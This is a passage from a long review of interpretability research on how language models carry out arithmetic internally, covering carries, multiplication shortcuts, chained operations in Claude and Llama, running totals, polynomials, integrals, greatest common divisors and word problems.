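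Yan takes this order as a sign that the model computes sums rather than recalling them. The sum appears at a similar depth in the other studies, since Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer in Llama 3 8B from layer 16 on and the Goodfire module is in layer 18 of a close relative. The carries are harder to interpret. In column addition a carry comes before the digit it affects, but here carries and sums became readable together. A network that never carries would also contain enough information for a probe to work out the carries. In 36 + 59, for instance, the sum's last digit, 5, is smaller than the 6 in 36, and this happens exactly when the units column produces a carry. A probe that finds a carry may therefore be inferring it from the digits rather than detecting a step in the model's calculation. The test for the sum was also fairly easy, because the probe had to distinguish ten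 neighbouring results, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) found that transformers trained for these two operations can learn to carry. For each column, the models work out whether it produces a carry by itself, and they resolve longer chains of carries only when they reach the answer. In 555,555,555 + 444,444,448, for example, the carry from the units column passes through eight columns that each sum to nine, changing every digit to the left of the units. Swapping only the deciding carry between two prompts changed only the digit that depended on it. This is much more direct evidence than a probe gives, but it comes from specialised models and doesn't show that Llama or Claude does the same.

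### Shortcuts from digit to digit

Multiplication gives a model more opportunity to get part of an answer with little computation. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B on products of numbers with three to five digits, with spaces between the digits so that each became a token. The models soon got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits was only about 10%, which is what guessing would achieve.

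Deng and colleagues explain the pattern by how many of the question's digits are needed to predict each digit of the answer. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the final 2 depends only on 8 × 9 = 72. The leading 1 can be predicted from 40 × 30 = 1,200, and this shortcut usually works. The 7 depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry from 8 × 9, so no pair of digits is enough to predict it. To measure this, they replaced some of the question's digits with zeros and counted how often the product still had the right digit in each place. When they kept only a few digits, the results had the same U shape as the models' accuracy.

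They conclude that models learn mappings from symbols to symbols and never learn the algorithm of multiplication. The first claim is well supported for the early stages of training. The data don't establish the second, because a learner on its way to a complete method would probably also master the easy digits first. They also report that the models use more of the digits as training goes on, and a rule that uses all of them correctly is multiplication. The experiment also provides little evidence about how an ordinary Llama 3.1 handles 48 × 39, because that model receives 48 and 39 as single tokens.

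### Why long multiplication is harder

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the obstacle in products of two four-digit numbers. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that a₀ is the units digit of the first factor and b₀ that of the second. The digits of the product are then

s_k = sum of all a_i × b_j with i + j = k

digit k = last digit of (s_k + carry from column k − 1)

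To multiply 48 × 39 column by column, start with the ones column, where 8 × 9 = 72 gives the digit 2 and a carry of 7. The tens column is 24 + 36 + 7 = 67, which gives 7 and a carry of 6. The hundreds column is 12 + 6 = 18, so the result is 1,872. With four-digit factors, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten one-digit products and the fifth on thirteen. Adding two numbers involves only two digits per column and a carry of at most 1.

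A small transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer was trained from scratch on 80,800 multiplication problems, seeing only the questions and answers. The numbers were written backwards so that the model could begin with the units. It got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of the whole products. It learned the units, tens and leading digits of the product first, then the hundreds digit, and it never learned the remaining four. A model with 12 layers did no better.

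An identical small model reached 100% with a training method called implicit chain of thought. At first, its training examples included the intermediate steps, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and answer were left. The model then had to work out the answer internally.

Bai and colleagues then compared the internals of the two models. In the successful one, each attention head in the first layer picks out one digit from each factor and stores the pair at a position before the answer. When the model is about to write a digit, heads in the second layer collect the pairs needed to compute it. A probe could read the running total of each column much more accurately from this model than from the failed one. The successful model also represents the ten digits on dials with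 periods of 2, 5 and 10, like those in GPT-J and Llama.

The team confirmed the diagnosis by training again on answers alone, with one extra target: at each digit, a simple readout from two attention heads had to predict the running total. The two-layer model then got 99% of the products right without seeing any written steps. Two layers are therefore enough, but ordinary training on answers alone does not produce the solution. Dziri and colleagues' failure to teach GPT-3 longer products may have a similar cause.

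Size may help more than the results from these small models suggest. Bai and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95% through standard training, which is far above 1% but still not a complete solution.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way researchers write the problem down. If the one-digit products are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This fairly corrects the idea that multiplication is inherently hard for neural networks. But a language model receives 4,817 × 3,926 as a line of tokens, so to answer without writing the steps it has to construct the equivalent of that grid internally, which the standard training failed to teach.

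## How are several operations chained inside one pass?

To work through (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 step by step in one pass, a network has to compute 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that a large model does this.

### 21, then 42, then 49

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and applied the Jacobian lens, which translates an internal state into the words it makes the model likely to say. They recorded how highly the lens ranked 21, 42 and 49 at each layer, reading it at the last token of the prompt. None of the three ranked high in roughly the first third of the network. All three then rose together until around layer 71, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about eight layers later,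 and 49 did so only in the final layers.

These layer numbers are percentages of the network's depth. The order is clear, but the timing is approximate because the researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percentage points apart.

The researchers changed these values to check whether the model uses them. They started with the bracket, A + B, which equals 21. They averaged the model's vectors over many prompts in which A + B equals some other value v, subtracted the average for prompts in which it equals 21, and added the result to the residual stream at a single layer. If the model uses the sum, its answer should move towards 2v + 7, which is 51 for v = 22. They repeated this at each layer and for many values of v, then did the same for the values 42 and 49.

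Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71. Replacing 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Replacing 21 later presumably does nothing because the network has already doubled it by then. Replacing it earlier probably fails because the sum has not formed yet, so the two averages don't differ in the right way.

This is stronger evidence than patching from a single other prompt, because many pairs of numbers add up to 22 and the average retains little about any one pair. The method also points to the same layers as the lens without using it. But Gurnee and colleagues don't give the number of prompts behind their averages, and the check covers only one expression. They also compared lenses on a larger set of order-of-operations prompts, where the Jacobian lens found the intermediate values much more reliably than the logit lens. This suggests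 the values are probably readable in other expressions, but it doesn't show when they appear.

A second set of experiments used the same expression in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers swapped lens directions to replace one of two intermediate values, 42 or 21, with 63. When 63 replaced 42, the most likely answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When it replaced 21, the most likely answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In each case, the network applied the remaining operations to the new value. If the swap had only pushed the model towards saying a particular number, it would not have mattered which value was replaced.

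Tracing which lens directions influenced others showed that the direction for 42 received input from 21 and from the word "doubled". The 2 in the prompt never appeared as a separate item. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. The network seems to merge the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation before applying it. It may do something similar with "+ 7", but the lens couldn't show this because no single token means "add seven".

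The first addition left no such trace. The 21 appeared already computed, and swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the network adds these two numbers in a form that can't be identified with the lens. They also caution that most of the influence on the answer comes from such unidentified parts, so the traced steps explain only part of the calculation.

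### Why do some number swaps fail?

By contrast, in the same team's test with simple facts, none of the 48 number-word swaps produced the expected answer at normal strength, while 42 of 48 country swaps did. The number words had also been only weakly present in the lens before the swaps.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect either that the model handles small numbers where the lens can't read them or that its directions for them don't match the lens's. A general mismatch is unlikely, since swapping 21 and 42 worked in Sonnet. Swapping failed for 4 and 17, which were written in the prompt, as the number words were. A model may represent numbers it has just read in a form the lens misses, and calculated results in a form closer to the one it uses to output them. The 7 only partly fits this explanation, since swapping it made the implied answer much more likely but not the most likely. My explanation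 also rests on one expression and on two experiments with different prompts, so it is only a guess.

An ablation provides evidence from a larger set of problems. At each position, across a band of layers, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell substantially more when it answered directly than when it wrote out its working. They take this to mean that with written steps, the network doesn't have to hold the intermediate values internally. This is plausible, but direct answers leave less room for error, so almost any damage to the network might reduce their accuracy more.

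### Calculating while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a model can calculate while it writes about something else. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly".

In the earlier readable layers, the top words were "arithmetic" and "math". Higher layers showed "nine" and then "seven", along with "answer" and "equals". In the final layers, the lens showed "edly", the next piece of the sentence. The logit lens also showed nine followed by seven. Neither number occurs in the expression or in the copied text, so the lens was not just showing words the model had read or was about to write.

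The researchers repeated this with other expressions and three sizes of Claude. When the prompt told the model to concentrate on the exercise, the result appeared in the lens in a substantial share of trials, generally more often in larger models. It almost never appeared when the prompt didn't include the exercise. Mentioning the expression without an instruction to concentrate worked almost as well as giving the instruction, so the models may evaluate some expressions just from reading them.

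A second task interfered with the calculation. When the model also had to concentrate on citrus fruits, the result reached the top five words in 72% of trials, down from 95%. The fruits and the result rarely appeared at the same token. In the main example, the fruits appeared at "ook" and the result at "on".

This experiment is weaker evidence for chaining within a single pass than the one with 49. The model makes a new pass for every token it copies, so it may have calculated the nine at an earlier token and carried it forward. The copied sentence is also the same whatever 3² − 2 equals, so the output can't show whether the model got seven from nine. With numbers this small, the model might have recalled both nine and seven instead of calculating them.

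### Which token does the work?

The network computes each value at a particular position in the text as well as in a particular layer. It could add 4 and 17 as soon as it reaches 17, or do all the operations at the equals sign.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how much of this freedom Llama 3 8B needs for sums such as 42 + 20 − 15. They took numbers from 0 to 100 and removed connections from the model in three stages:

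1. In the first 15 of its 32 layers, no token could use information about the other numbers. The researchers replaced each token's vector with its average over sums in which the other numbers varied. The vector at 42 could still record that it belonged to a three-number sum, but nothing about the 20 or the 15.
2. In the next two layers, only the last token could read from the others.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token worked alone.

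(Throughout the last two stages, every token could still attend to the marker that begins the text, because the model fails without it.)

The table shows how often the intact models were right, and what share of those correct answers survived the restriction.

| Task | Llama 3 8B, intact | Answers kept | Llama 3.1 8B, intact | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
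| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |

With one more layer of waiting, performance collapsed. The transfer needs few attention heads. The two layers have 64 in total, and the model still got 95.5% of the A + B + C sums right without the 59 least important ones. Three of the remaining five heads each fetch one of the three numbers.

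In the restricted model, 42 and 20 are not combined before the last token, so a running total at an earlier position isn't necessary. The intact model might still compute one as another way to reach the answer. Mamidanna and colleagues have two reasons to think that the restricted model shows how the intact one works. First, the logit lens shows the answer appearing around layer 24 in both. Second, in the intact model, cutting the last token's connections to the numbers in layer 15 alone greatly reduced accuracy on every task.

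The layout is specific to bare sums and simple phrasings of them. On word problems about cookies and on short Python programs, the restricted Llama 3 8B kept at most 2% of its correct answers, although the intact model answered nearly all of both correctly. In two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, the last token needed seven or eight layers to collect the numbers, and the restricted models kept about 62% and 65% of their correct additions.

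Mamidanna and colleagues also read their results as evidence against "inter-layer hopping", in which a model finishes one step in earlier layers and the next step in later ones. I don't think the experiment supports this. It limits where the model can calculate, but the 15 layers it leaves at the last token may be enough to compute A + B and then add C. Adding three numbers also doesn't require a particular order. A network that adds by turning dials could turn them by all three numbers at once, but it couldn't calculate (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 that way.

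The result is therefore compatible with the one for Opus 4.5, where 21, 42 and 49 also appeared one after another at the last token. The Claude models may still do some of the computation earlier in the text. In the analysis of Sonnet 4.5, the 21 received input from the position of 17 but none from the position of 4. This would be expected if the network had already combined the two numbers at 17, though the analysis doesn't establish this.

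### Parsing first, calculating later

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied expressions that mix operations, such as 3 + (6 − 2). They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers. To find out what a vector contains, they copied it from the run on this expression into a run on 0 + (0 − 0) and let the model finish. An answer of 4 indicates that the vector held the intermediate value, and an answer of 7 indicates that it held the final result.

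In Qwen, some attention heads up to about layer 28 link brackets with operators and operators with their numbers, which amounts to parsing the expression. Over these layers, the numbers gradually become harder to decode at their own positions. This decline speeds up around layer 30, and from layer 31 the intermediate and final values can be decoded at the last token. So Qwen too seems to calculate at the end of the prompt.

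The intermediate value did not behave the same way in all expressions. Li and colleagues sorted 32 forms into three groups:

| Intermediate value at the last token | Number of forms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls as the final result takes over | 9 | (a × b) + c, a + (b − c) |
| Rises only together with the final result | 16 | a × (b + c), (a − b) × c |
| Stays almost flat | 7 | (a + b) × c, a − (b + c) |

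The first pattern is what we would expect if the network computed the intermediate value and then used it. But Qwen shows almost no sign of the bracket's value in expressions of the form (a + b) × c, while Opus 4.5 shows it clearly in (4 + 17) * 2, which has that form. The method may have missed the value in Qwen, although the logit lens gave similar results. Qwen may also take another route, such as 4 × 2 + 17 × 2, which never produces 21. Oddly, a × (b + c) falls into a different group, even though swapping the factors doesn't change the value. The way an expression is written seems to affect how the model calculates it.

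Li and colleagues tested whether the final result of (a − b) + (c − d) depends on the two intermediate differences. They disabled the 32 attention heads that contribute most to layer 33, where the differences mainly appear. This lowered the share of prompts with a readable value from 47% to 27% for the first difference, from 36% to 21% for the second, and from 81% to 26% for the final result. When they instead disabled the 32 heads that contribute most to layer 36, where the final result starts to appear, the differences remained readable in 47% and 42% of prompts, but the final result was readable in only 21%.

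A chain would produce that pattern, but two details don't fit a simple chain. The final result was readable in 81% of prompts, although each difference was readable in fewer than half. And the two most important heads for layer 36 fetch a and c from the prompt, which would be unnecessary if the network only had to add two finished differences. Li and colleagues conclude that neither "memory" nor "reasoning" accurately describes what the model does.

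In all these models, the calculation seems to start late. The numbers reach Llama's last token after 15 of 32 layers, Qwen's results appear after about 30 of 48, and in Opus 4.5 the 21 reaches first place 71% of the way through. If each further step in Opus takes another 8% of the depth, as the step from 21 to 42 did, Opus could do only about four dependent operations in one pass. This is a crude extrapolation from a single prompt, and the model may start earlier on longer expressions, but it suggests that a model can do far fewer arithmetic steps in sequence than it has layers.

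### A running total for fifteen numbers

Models can add long lists of numbers without writing the steps. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best models of that time could answer sums of up to 15 two-digit numbers. One example has twelve numbers: 17 + 38 + 32 + 87 + 47 + 28 + 17 + 21 + 53 + 15 + 18 + 76 = 449. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and for small models it was close to zero once a list reached five numbers.

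Chen and colleagues proposed that the models keep a hidden running total. In 13 + 24 + 41, the model would compute 37 at the second plus sign, then add 41. This would spread the computation across several tokens, whereas Llama can do all of it at the last token.

Probes trained on Qwen-72B picked the current total from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The probes were right 100%, 99%, 74% and 62% of the time at the second to fifth plus signs, and 37% of the time at the equals sign. Totals at earlier plus signs also became readable in earlier layers. The model seems to keep a running total that becomes less exact with each addition.

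But these probes had a hidden layer, which makes them better at adding numbers themselves than a linear probe would be. This matters most for the model's first ten layers, where probe accuracy was 92% at the second plus sign and still 75% at the equals sign. Accuracy stayed high even when the prompt told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple". Chen and colleagues think these layers calculate automatically, whatever the task. The layers might instead just bring the numbers together, leaving the probe to add them. The researchers argue against this because probes did similarly well when the formula contained a subtraction, but a probe can learn to subtract too.

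To test whether the model uses the total of the first two numbers, researchers blocked all tokens after the second plus sign from reading those numbers. Any information about them then had to pass through the plus sign. On sums of one-digit numbers, Qwen-72B still answered many correctly, though far fewer than without the block. The plus sign must therefore carry useful information about both numbers, which could be their total or separate copies of the two digits.

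This experiment and the one on Llama both force a model to use one route and test whether it can still do the task. Llama performed almost as well when it had to do the whole calculation at the last token, while Qwen-72B performed much worse when it had to rely on the plus sign. This makes the last token the more likely place for short sums, but the two experiments used different models and tasks. Long lists may well also depend on earlier positions.

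### When the steps come in a convenient order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, give the main reason to doubt that models chain operations in general. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems of up to five steps, such as "m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22, b = ?". All arithmetic was modulo 23 so that every number was a single token.

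When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every new problem with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of problems with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven, although its training data included no problems that long.

Patching showed that the model worked step by step. Each equation's result formed at the end of that equation, and the model used it in higher layers when processing the next one. When the researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations but kept the second result the same, the effect of the change faded from the third equation on. The model also failed completely when each token could attend only to its own equation, and recovered quickly when tokens could also attend to the previous equation.

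They then trained a model on the same problems with the equations shuffled. It solved only about 40% of the five-step problems, even when tested with the equations in order. It failed mostly on problems that subtract a variable from a number. With the equations in order, it solved 92% of five-step problems without such a subtraction, 20% of those with one and 4% of those with two.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the model skips the variables and combines the numbers directly. For the problem above, the shortcut gives the correct answer, 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22. If the second equation is z = 11 − m instead, the correct answer is still 22, but the shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23. A model that calculated m and then z would not find the second version especially hard, and the accuracy of the model trained on ordered equations varied only slightly.

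Large models from 2024 had the same weakness. When GPT-4o answered three-step problems directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% if two of the equations subtracted a variable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B also failed on such problems. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without these subtractions than on three-step problems with two of them, so the subtractions mattered more than the number of steps. Lin and colleagues conclude that large models probably also rely on shortcuts when they don't write out the steps.

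### Does the shortcut explain the result for Opus 4.5?

The shortcut that Lin and colleagues describe can't explain how Opus 4.5 gets 49 from (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. The shortcut works because a string of additions and subtractions can be combined in any order, without intermediate results. The multiplication prevents this. A network could still avoid computing 4 + 17 by doubling 4 and 17 separately, as 8 + 34 + 7, but then it wouldn't use 21. In Opus, replacing 21 changed the answer, and only at the depth where 21 appeared.

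However, a model that ignored the brackets and worked from left to right would also go from 21 to 42 to 49 and get the right answer. The expression is as convenient as the ordered equations on which GPT-2 succeeded, because each result is needed immediately and always comes before the next operator. The experiment thus confirms, in a much larger model, that a network can carry out such steps internally, but it doesn't show what Opus does when the steps come in an awkward order. The large models that failed on awkward subtractions were all older than Opus 4.5, so their failures don't show this either.

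An expression such as 100 − (4 + 17) * 2 would be a better test. The correct value is 58, while working from left to right without the brackets gives (100 − 4 + 17) * 2 = 226. If 21 and then 42 appeared inside the model, and replacing the 21 with 22 changed the answer to 56, neither shortcut could explain the result.

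## Do models evaluate factorials, polynomials and equations silently?

A cubic polynomial takes more operations than (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, and a factorial can take any number of them, so testing both could show how much models can calculate without writing the steps. There is much less evidence for these than for short sums, and most of it comes from small models trained on a single task or from models that wrote out their steps.

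### Polynomials in 2021

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) compared direct answers with written steps for evaluating polynomials of degree three or less, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The coefficients and the values of x were whole numbers from −10 to 10, and the results had to lie between −1,000 and 1,000. The researchers used 10,000 polynomials for training and 2,000 for testing. With written steps, the model gave the value of each term on its own line (−7, 7 and 5 in the example) and then the total.

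| | Largest model (137 billion parameters), four examples in the prompt | Model with 8 billion parameters, after training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8.8% | 31.8% |
| Written steps | 20.1% | 50.7% |

Even the 8.8% may involve very little evaluation. At x = 0 a polynomial equals its last coefficient, and at x = 1, the sum of its coefficients. If all 21 values of x were equally likely, one problem in seven used −1, 0 or 1. The limit on the results probably raised that share, because large values of x often give results above 1,000.

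Even with written steps, the model also had to do a good deal of the calculation silently. For 7x³ at x = 5, it had to write 875 without first writing 5³ = 125. This may be one reason the trained model still got half of the problems wrong with written steps.

These scores are a historical baseline. GPT-6 Astra makes no mistakes on a benchmark of plain arithmetic with direct answers, so a current model would probably score far above 8.8% on cubics. But that benchmark doesn't test polynomials, so it doesn't show how large the improvement is.

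### Why factorials make a poor test

A factorial has only one input, so twenty stored facts are enough to answer every question up to 20!, a number with 19 digits. A correct answer to 12! or 15! is therefore little better evidence of calculation than a correct answer to 5!. By contrast, the coefficients and values of x that Nye and colleagues allowed can form about four million different polynomial questions.

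Looking inside the model would not easily show whether it calculates 7! either. Working from left to right gives 2, 6, 24, 120 and 720 along the way, which are all factorials themselves. Many tables of factorials list 720 right before 5,040, so a network might represent both numbers without multiplying anything. If 720 didn't appear, the network could still have multiplied the factors in pairs.

Replacing 720 with 120 inside the network would be more informative, because a model that multiplies by 7 should then answer 840, while a model that moves one place along a memorised list should answer 720. No published study appears to have tried this, or to have systematically tested direct answers on factorials.

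The available examples don't test silent calculation. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) prints two Llama models' answers to 5!, but both models wrote out their steps. The example instead shows a difference in length, since both models reached 120 but the larger one used 2,891 tokens, 23 times as many as the smaller one.

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) turns fixed test questions into templates with changeable numbers. One question gives the last 18 digits of 20! and asks for the first. You can answer it without calculating 20!, because 20! is divisible by 9, so its digits must add up to a multiple of 9. The known digits add up to 52, so the missing one is 2. Models of the time answered the original question correctly, but open-weight models without a calculator failed when the numbers changed. This pattern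 fits recall of a published answer better than calculation or use of the divisibility rule, but it comes from one question and the models are now old.

### Integrals in one go

Language models have done much better at symbolic rewriting than at numerical evaluation. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained six-layer transformers to output integrals directly. Integrating a function means finding another function whose derivative is the original. For example, the integral of 2x sin x + x² cos x is x² sin x.

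Training required millions of functions with known integrals, which the researchers produced in three ways. In forward generation, they made up a function and had a computer algebra program integrate it. In backward generation, they made up the integral and differentiated it to get the function, which is always possible and much faster. They also combined known integrals using integration by parts, a rule that turns one integral into another.

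On new problems generated in the same way as its training data, the model's top answer was right 93.6% of the time for problems made by forward generation, 98.4% for backward generation and 96.8% for integration by parts. On 500 problems made by backward generation, it beat Mathematica, which solved 84% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. That comparison favours the model because it had trained on 40 million problems made in the same way.

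Accuracy fell sharply when the test problems came from a different generator than the training problems. A model trained on forward problems solved only 17.2% of backward problems, and a model trained on backward problems solved only 27.5% of forward ones, even though a problem counted as solved if any of 50 proposed answers was correct. Backward problems average 70 tokens and their solutions 21, while forward problems average 19 tokens and their solutions 50. The model trained on backward problems had learned that integration makes expressions shorter, and it failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. Training on all three kinds of problem raised accuracy to at least 94% on each.

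But the models did more than match stored problems. A model trained only on forward problems could integrate some functions that the program used to create its training data could not. For one differential equation, all ten of a model's top answers were correct, though they looked quite different.

This is less clearly silent work, because a solution with 21 tokens takes at least 21 forward passes, and in each pass the model can read the part of the solution it has already written. The early part of the answer therefore serves partly as working for the rest, which is hardly possible with an answer as short as "49". Lample and Charton tested only the output, so their results don't show which intermediate expressions, if any, the network formed.

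### Simplifying polynomials with and without steps

Agarwal, Aditya and Goyal (2021), in *Analyzing the Nuances of Transformers' Polynomial Simplification Abilities*, asked for the steps as well. Their task was to multiply out a polynomial and collect its terms. For (2x + 3x)(4x + 1) + 5x, the steps would be

5x(4x + 1) + 5x

20x² + 5x + 5x

20x² + 10x

They trained small transformers either to give the final answer directly or to produce one step at a time. A stepwise solution counted as correct only if every step was right. They kept the simplified forms of the test polynomials out of the training data, because earlier researchers had found a high chance of such overlap in Lample and Charton's data. The table shows the results for polynomials in one variable.

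| Polynomials | Final form at once | Every step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small coefficients | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Medium coefficients | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Large coefficients | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| Very large coefficients | 78.9% | 79.7% |
| Higher degree | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| More terms | 89.8% | 76.3% |

Direct answers did about as well as written steps, and sometimes much better. A written solution can fail at any step, which would explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Nye and colleagues found. On polynomials with more terms, individual steps were right 95.8% of the time. At that rate, all six steps of a solution would be right about 77% of the time, close to the 76.3% in the table. The experiment shows that a small network can learn to go straight to the simplified form if it trains on millions of such problems, but not that writing steps hurts.

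For polynomials in one variable, more than 80% of the errors in the stepwise solutions came from multiplication steps. When the researchers let the model leave numerical products to a calculator, writing [3*4]x² instead of 12x², the share of fully correct solutions with large coefficients rose from 84.6% to 95.7%. The change made no difference for higher-degree polynomials. When they trained the same kind of network on arithmetic alone, with long numbers, addition quickly reached 99% accuracy, while multiplication stayed below 1% after two million examples. These networks could handle much of the algebra and had trouble mainly with the arithmetic.

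### Thirteen correct divisors

A model can also score highly with a method that works only for some answers. *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (Charton, 2023) gives an unusually complete account of such a case. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, such as 42 for 84 and 126. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division with remainder.

Charton trained transformers with four layers on pairs of numbers up to a million and asked for the divisor directly. With numbers in ordinary decimal notation, the model was right 84.7% of the time. But when Charton tested every possible answer from 1 to 100 separately, the model could give only 13 of them correctly:

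1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100

The model gave almost all pairs with the same greatest common divisor the same answer, which was always the largest number on the list that divided both inputs. It output 5 when the correct answer was 15, and 1 when the correct answer was 7. For 84 and 126, whose greatest common divisor is 42, the rule gives 2.

The list contains only products of 2s and 5s because the final digits of a decimal number show whether these divide it. For instance, a number ending in 25, 50, 75 or 00 is divisible by 25, but divisibility by 3 or 7 can't be determined from the last digits. When Charton wrote the numbers in base 31, their last digits showed only whether 31 divided them, and accuracy fell to 61.3%.

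The score looks good because large common divisors are rare. The chance that two random numbers have k as their greatest common divisor is

P(k) = 6 / (π² k²)

which is 61% for k = 1. Adding up this formula for the 13 numbers on the list gives about 84%, so the rule accounts for nearly the whole score. Size was not the problem either. In base 30, a network with one layer and fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and one with 24 layers and 714 million parameters scored 93.4%.

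Charton worked all this out from the answers alone, without probes. The same method could be used to test polynomials. Scoring each value of x separately would show whether a model handles only convenient values, which may not be visible from its accuracy on random problems.

### From specialised models to general ones

These results depend heavily on training, so they don't show that transformers can integrate but can't find common divisors. When Charton included many more small numbers in the training data, the decimal model learned 48 of the first 100 divisors instead of 13. In the multiplication experiments of Bai and colleagues, two identical networks reached less than 1% and 100% accuracy because they were trained differently.

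General language models are trained on arithmetic, algebra, programs and worked solutions in many formats. They get far fewer examples of any one task than a specialised network does, but a skill learned from one task may help with another. They are also much larger and split numbers into tokens differently. A specialised network can show that some kind of silent computation is possible at a given size, but neither its success nor its failure shows whether Claude or Llama has learned to do it.

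Gorceix, Le Chenadec and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B extra training in algebra and tested it on word problems about swimming pools that lead to quadratic equations, such as x² + x = 2. Before this training, the model usually set up the equation but then tried to factor it too hastily. It solved 14% of the problems when all solutions were whole numbers and 8% when none were. Training on the quadratic formula raised these scores to 39% and 35%.

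The skill transferred poorly between notations. A model that had practised on fractions written as A/B could not handle the same problem written as A × 1/B. The researchers wrote out the solutions step by step, so these problems provide no evidence that models solve equations silently. They do show a danger in using equations to test for silent solving. A model can correctly guess x = 1 for x² + x = 2 without solving the equation, and checking the guess takes much less work than solving it.

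### Subtraction before the numbers

To solve a word problem, a model must work out what to calculate and then calculate it. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the two steps separately. One problem says that Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. In one version, the model had to give the result, 10. In another, it had to give only the expression, 12 × 50/60. A third version replaced the numbers in the story with $x and y minutes, making the answer x × y/60. The researchers also gave the model the numerical expression without the story and asked for its value.

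Without written steps, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were better at giving the expression than at calculating its value. Allowing a chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 59 percentage points across four models on the bare calculations, but by only 7 on the expressions with letters. Cheng and colleagues conclude that wrong direct answers often reflect weak arithmetic rather than a failure to understand the problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model can build an expression piece by piece over many tokens but has few or no opportunities to do this with a number. Writing the expression may therefore already provide some of the steps that a chain of thought would add.

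The patching experiments avoid this objection because they examine the model as it produces a number. In Llama 3 8B, on simple addition and subtraction story problems, information about the operation reaches the last token around layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrive in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins around layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found their addition module at the same depth in Llama 3.1 8B.

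To check this order, the researchers copied the last token's state from a story about 5 + 3 into one about 11 − 7. If the state holds only the operation, the model should add the second story's numbers and get 18. If it also holds the numbers, the answer should move towards 8. Copying the state at layer 14 favoured 18. From layer 15 on, the copied state also included the numbers and the preference for 18 weakened. By layer 18, copying the state gave 8.

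They then copied the state from a story with letters, whose answer was x − y, into a story about 5 + 3, and the model's preferred answer changed from 8 to 2. The story with letters had no numbers, so the state can't have contained a finished result. This also worked with multiplication and division, and with stories that had little wording in common.

This is good evidence that Llama chooses subtraction before it subtracts, but weaker evidence that it forms the whole expression x − y. The copied state may contain only something like "subtract", with the order of the numbers coming from the second story. The researchers focused on problems with one or two operations because models often fail longer ones without written steps.

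The order of events may explain why Llama 3 8B could still do bare sums, but not word problems, when Mamidanna and colleagues stopped its tokens from exchanging information in the first 15 layers. The prompt for a bare sum includes the operation, but the model apparently needs those layers to work out which operation a word problem requires.

### A test that could separate recall, shortcuts and computation

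A better experiment would combine unfamiliar problems with changes to the model's internal state, and ensure that the model answers without writing out steps. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 29 open-weight models wrote long answers a third of the time when told to show no working, so they started the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. A chain of thought improved the most accurate model's score by 16 percentage points over these forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when merely asked to be brief. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in some flagship models, so an open model would be the safer choice.

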